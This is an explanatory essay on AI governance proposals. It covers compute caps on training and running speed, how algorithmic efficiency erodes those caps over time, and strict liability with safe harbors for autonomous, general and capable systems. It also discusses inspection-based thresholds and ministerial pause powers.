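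The plan is practical partly because few companies are involved. One firm, ASML, makes the machines needed to etch advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. Smuggled chips and older ones without the security features would be harder to control, and so would a country that learned to make its own chips.

### Would the caps stop anything?

As of March 2025, no one had trained a model with as much as 10^27 FLOP, the limit set by Aguirre's cap. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models of 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, which is less than a tenth of that limit, so the cap would have allowed them.

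The same problem affects a milder American proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. According to Congress Docket, the bill defines an advanced AI system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless Congress approves a different definition. Little more than a year later, most of Anthropic's new models fell below that threshold.

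The cap on running speed, 10^20 FLOP/s, also allows more than it seems to. If a model uses a trillion of its weights for each word fragment, at about two operations per weight, and writes 100 fragments a second, one copy needs 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s. A single system could therefore run 500,000 copies at once before reaching the cap. For comparison, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem.

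MIRI's 2025 draft agreement is much stricter. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute, and monitor those above 10^22. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. At a realistic 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a group hiding a cluster below that size could not easily train a forbidden model.

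A limit that low would stop work on every successor to Fable 5.2, but it would also cover Evo 2. The draft allows exceptions for fields that officials consider safe, such as medicine and self-driving cars. Someone then has to decide which projects are really about medicine, so the rule loses some of the clarity that made a numerical limit attractive.

### How fast a cap wears out

A fixed cap becomes weaker as developers learn to get more from the same computation. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, 10^27 FLOP buys 36 times as much after two years, so it is worth what 3.6 × 10^28 would have been at the start. If efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, regulators who want to hold capability constant have to keep lowering the cap:

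cap after *t* years = 10^27 ÷ *g*^*t*

Aguirre cites a slower estimate from image recognition, where the computation needed for a given result fell by a factor of 2.5 each year.

| Years after the cap begins | Cap needed if *g* = 2.5 | Cap needed if *g* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| 4 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 7.7 × 10^23 |

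With sixfold growth, the cap would fall below Evo 2's total in the fourth year. By then, a rule that at first affected only the largest AI companies would also affect university laboratories.

The EU's fixed thresholds have the same weakness. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If efficiency has improved sixfold a year since then, a developer could now train an equally capable model with about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP. That is below even the EU's indicator for a general-purpose model, although regulators could still classify it as one based on what it can do.

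Cheaper hardware also makes enforcement harder. Aguirre cites a finding that the cost of a given level of performance falls by about 30% a year. If this decline is separate from the sixfold yearly gain in algorithms, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $14 million in two years (0.7² ÷ 36 ≈ 0.014). Far more organizations could afford that, and each would need monitoring.

The sixfold rate might not continue under a cap, because researchers often discover better methods by running large experiments, which a cap would limit. MIRI's draft goes further and bans some AI research, including work on more efficient training. If the ban worked, it would slow the erosion of the cap, but regulators can count chips much more easily than they can detect new ideas.

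Aguirre expects the caps to become less effective over time and would let the international agency lower them. He sees their main value as gaining time. But lowering a cap can't take back models that developers trained legally before the change.

### Making the riskiest systems expensive

Aguirre argues that a cap high enough to permit useful AI may not prevent AGI, so he proposes strict liability for AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable at once. The developer would have to pay for any harm the system caused, even if nobody had been careless. American courts already apply this standard to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as using explosives, and to keeping wild animals. Liability would also be joint and several, so victims could recover the full amount from any company that shared responsibility.

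A developer could return to ordinary liability, which usually requires proof of fault, by qualifying for a safe harbor.

| Safe harbor | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| Small | Compute below a threshold at least ten times lower than the caps |
| Weak | Performance below human expert level at the intended tasks |
| Narrow | A fixed and quite limited set of tasks, for which the developer designed and trained the system |
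| Passive | Very little ability to act or complete long tasks without direct human control, even after modest changes |
| Guaranteed | A mathematical proof of safety, or an analysis showing negligible expected harm |

An agency or accredited auditor would have to approve the developer's case, except on the compute threshold, which needs only credible estimates. This puts the burden of proof on the people who know the system best. Mistakes also do less damage than under a ban, because a system on the wrong side of the line costs more to insure but stays legal.

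AlphaFold 2 and Evo 2 would easily qualify as narrow and passive. Aguirre notes that an expert virology system should probably face stricter regulation even if it is narrow and passive, so narrowness alone can't exempt a system from stricter rules.

Fable 5.2 seems a clear case for strict liability because it is general, performs at expert level in many fields and can work as an agent for hours, but the safe harbor for small systems might exempt it. One tenth of the training cap is 10^26 FLOP, and most of the Claude models of 2026 were trained with less than that. Aguirre says "at least" ten times below the cap, so regulators could choose a much lower figure, but they would then have to keep lowering it.

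Developers could exploit other safe harbors. The test for weakness depends on the tasks a system is intended for, so a company could describe its model as an office assistant and not mention its ability in physics. A company could also sell a model that only answers questions and leave customers to add the software that turns it into an agent. Aguirre's phrase about modest changes is meant to prevent this. But if courts applied it strictly, almost no strong language model would count as passive.

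Aguirre's examples show how uncertain the categories are. He lists MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, as having strong generality, alongside GPT-4. But MuZero's developers trained it separately for each game, and it couldn't write text. It is adaptable but not broad, and a court would need to know which of those counts as generality under the law.

Even if the law sorted AI systems perfectly, liability would not strongly deter the largest disasters. A company can't lose more than it has, and no one could sue after a disaster that killed everyone. Suppose a model earns its developer $3 billion a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, so the model should not be in use. But if the company has only $100 billion to lose, its own expected loss is $1 billion a year, and it still expects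 to profit from using the model.

Aguirre would add personal liability for executives in cases of gross negligence or willful misconduct, with criminal penalties for the worst of them. He also wants judges to be able to halt dangerous work before it causes harm. He agrees that liability is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale risks in the long run, and values it mainly because it could start quickly. By comparison, the EU AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law.

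A broader liability bill is already before the US Senate. The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin, would let people harmed by AI systems sue the companies in federal court, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64*. The bill would give companies a reason to make all their products safer, but not Aguirre's incentive to avoid combining autonomy, generality and intelligence.

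### Inspect first, ban later

A compute threshold that wrongly catches a permitted system does much less harm if it triggers an inspection instead of a ban. Evo 2's developers could fill in a form and answer some questions, but a ban would end their project. Lawmakers could therefore set a low compute threshold for inspection and ban only the systems that fail.

Aguirre's proposed regulations already work partly this way. A developer could train a system with one of the three dangerous properties without permission, but would have to register a system with two and get government approval before training a system with all three. The only outright ban is on exceeding the compute caps. A superhuman general-purpose system that stayed under the caps could be legal if its developer guaranteed a limit on the risk of major harm and built in a shutdown switch that no one could remove.

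Officials would have to approve the most dangerous systems before training, when no one knows exactly what they will be able to do. They could instead require tests during training. If a developer had to stop for testing each time the total computation doubled, a run that grew from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP would need six or seven stops. As algorithms became more efficient, each doubling would add more capability, so the tests would have to become more frequent.

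ControlAI's draft includes a power that would suit this arrangement. If a precursor skill approached a level that threatened national security, a minister could order the developer to stop for up to six months, even if the developer had broken no law. The minister could renew the order only after reviewing the evidence and giving Parliament the reasons.
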